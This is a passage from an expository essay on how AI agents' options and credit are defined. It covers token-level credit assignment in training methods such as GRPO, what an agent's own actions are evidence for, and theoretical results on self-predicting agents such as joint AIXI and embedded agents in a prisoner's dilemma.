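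A whole run includes too much to be an option. "A run in which the agent sends the call and the customer is refunded" is worth 10 because it includes the payment system's reply. The corresponding option would be a policy, which specifies how the agent responds to each possible reply but not which reply it gets.

### Assigning credit

In training, the choice of unit determines which parts of a run get credit for the reward. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) points out that the agent usually receives a single reward at the end of a task, while training has to adjust the probability of every token. This means deciding how much credit each action deserves, and then how to divide it among that action's tokens. GRPO, a common training method, avoids both decisions by giving every token in a run the same credit.

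GRPO samples several runs of one task and calculates each run's advantage by subtracting the average reward from the run's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose five runs of the refund task all send the call, and four succeed while one locks the account. The average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 20, so each successful run has an advantage of 0.5 and the failed run has an advantage of −2. If the failed run began with a clear and helpful explanation to the customer, every word of that explanation gets −2 as well.

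This is crude, but it keeps commands separate from results. Suppose a sixth run passes the case to a person and gets a reward of 1. Its advantage is about 0.05, while the five runs that send the call now have an average advantage of about −0.01. Training makes passing the case on slightly more likely, which is correct. The failures count against sending the call because the same call appears in both the successful and the failed runs.

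Other methods assign credit to smaller units. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes GiGPO, which looks for situations that recur in different runs and compares what the agent did next in each. This is close to how decision theory compares options, since it holds the situation fixed and varies the action. According to the paper, such methods still don't separate reasoning tokens from action tokens within a step. The method in *How Much, Then Where* fixes the credit for each executed action before dividing it among the tokens. The total doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so a wordy tool call gets no more credit than a short one with the same effect.

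*VETTA* (2026) gives an example that assigns credit to both turns and tokens. In a text-based household game, an agent has to look at a book under a desk lamp. It goes to a desk (an advantage of 1.494), picks up the book (2.348) and uses the lamp (1.875), each in a separate turn. The method adjusts the credit for each token, with the adjustments averaging zero over the response. In the last turn, "desklamp" gains 0.421, for a total of 2.296. In the second turn, "take" gains 0.180 and "from" loses 0.695.

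The adjustment for "from" is hard to interpret as a judgement about a choice, because the agent was choosing to pick up the book and "from" is only part of the form of the command. One successful run isn't enough to show whether the adjustment helps training. A unit can be useful for training without being a sensible option to evaluate, because training has to change the probability of every token, whereas an agent making a decision only has to compare the things it might do.

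### What an action is evidence for

The unit also affects how much an agent can learn from its own choice. A language model's output depends on its input text, its trained weights, and the random numbers used to select tokens. Suppose fraudulent customers write more persuasive messages, so the refund agent sends the call more often for them. Someone who knows only that the agent sent the call has some evidence of fraud. But the agent has the customer's message, and if it has taken all of that text into account, it learns nothing more about the customer from its next action.

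The action can still be evidence about the weights, and so about anything else that depends on them. If a thousand copies of the model are answering similar customers, one copy sending the call is evidence that others will too. The call may also be evidence about a prediction made by someone who tested the model.

How much evidence remains depends on how much the agent has already written. Suppose its reasoning has reached a point where a refund call nearly always follows, whatever the weights are. The call then gives the agent almost no new evidence about the other copies, because the reasoning has already provided it. If the agent had evaluated the whole message before writing any of it, the reasoning would have been part of the action, and the action would have carried all the evidence. EDT can therefore recommend different things when applied to tokens and to messages, as it did with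 actions and policies. By the time the model chooses its last few tokens, it is like Eells's agent, who has noticed which way she is inclined to choose.

### Agents that predict their own actions

To use evidence of this kind, an agent needs probabilities for its own actions. Most recent theory about this starts from AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Roughly, AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But it treats itself as outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a video game player, who only watches the screen and presses buttons.

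Joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI, uses one probability distribution to predict both its own actions and its percepts. When it supposes that it takes an action, it gives more weight to hypotheses under which that action was likely, so its reasoning has been described as a kind of action-evidential decision theory.

Joint AIXI's predictions can provably fail in a trivial environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step, and its reward is always the number it has just chosen. A person would quickly learn this, and so would ordinary AIXI. But for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct reward does not converge to 1. No program could generate this sequence, and joint AIXI considers only programs.

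The failure depends partly on a feature of the distribution. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if we rescale them to add up to 1 at each step, the agent's predictions become correct in every deterministic environment whose percepts never run out, whatever actions it takes. They leave open whether anything similar holds for environments involving chance. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome sequence, so they haven't shown that its prediction failure would lead it to behave badly.

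Meulemans and colleagues try to avoid the problem by giving the agent hypotheses that can include agents like itself. They call each hypothesis a universe, and it describes both the agent's behaviour and everything else. If w is the weight of a universe given the history, then supposing action a changes the weight to

w × P(a | history, this universe) / P(a | history)

The agent then uses the new weights to predict what will follow a. For example, suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that may be an exact copy of it. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Let q be the agent's credence that its opponent is a copy, and suppose that otherwise the opponent is as likely to cooperate as to defect. If the agent's own choice is no evidence about whether it faces a copy, then

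V(cooperate) = 1 + q

V(defect) = 2 − q

so it cooperates if q is more than one half. CDT recommends defecting however large q is, because defecting gains 1 whatever the opponent does.

Their main results assume that the agent has what they call a grain of truth, meaning it gives some positive weight to the true universe, including itself. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts will almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. In repeated games, such agents approach a state where each does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. They also prove that predictors with a grain of truth exist, though no computer could run them. Finally, they prove that if an agent's beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment, it behaves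 exactly like an agent that considers itself separate from the world.

A further theorem implies that an agent that favours simple universes will not start with independent beliefs. If describing an agent takes a thousand bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about two thousand, but describing two copies takes only slightly more than a thousand. Universes with copies are therefore much simpler and get much more weight. So the agent has a reason to expect its choices to correlate with those of similar agents. EDT and CDT still disagree about whether it should cooperate because of that correlation.

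Meulemans and colleagues chose EDT partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. They compare their agent's predictions to those of a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the tokens of its own tool calls. A language model therefore has act probabilities of some sort, even if Spohn and Levi are right about ideal agents. But its probabilities also determine which token it selects, whereas the agents in this theory predict their actions with one part of their model and choose them by comparing values.

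One version of the agent assumes that it will always choose the best action later, so it ignores its predictions about itself when it plans. The other looks one step ahead and relies on those predictions for everything after that. Suppose the refund agent expects that after looking up the account, it will ignore the result and send the call half the time. The first version values the lookup at 8.2, and the second at 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.1.

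Meulemans and colleagues, like Everitt and colleagues, assume that every action has a positive probability. As with the walker's umbrella, this doesn't guarantee a sensible value for an unlikely action. Suppose the refund agent is nearly certain that it will pass a case on, and believes that if it did send the call, there would be a 0.9 chance that somebody had tampered with it, making the outcome worth −40. Even if the call now succeeds 95% of the time, so that sending it is normally worth 7.5,

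V(send the call) = 0.1 × 7.5 + 0.9 × (−40) = −35.25

So the agent never sends the call and never finds out that its belief was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that beliefs like this can make any fixed policy look best to the agent, in any environment. Their convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees accurate predictions only about what follows the actions the agent takes. They suggest that the agent may need to explore deliberately, but note that random exploration can be unsafe.

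This theory doesn't explain where an agent's options come from. All three works assume a finite set of actions from the start. If a designer put "the refund is made" in that set, an agent that predicted itself perfectly would still give it a value of 10.
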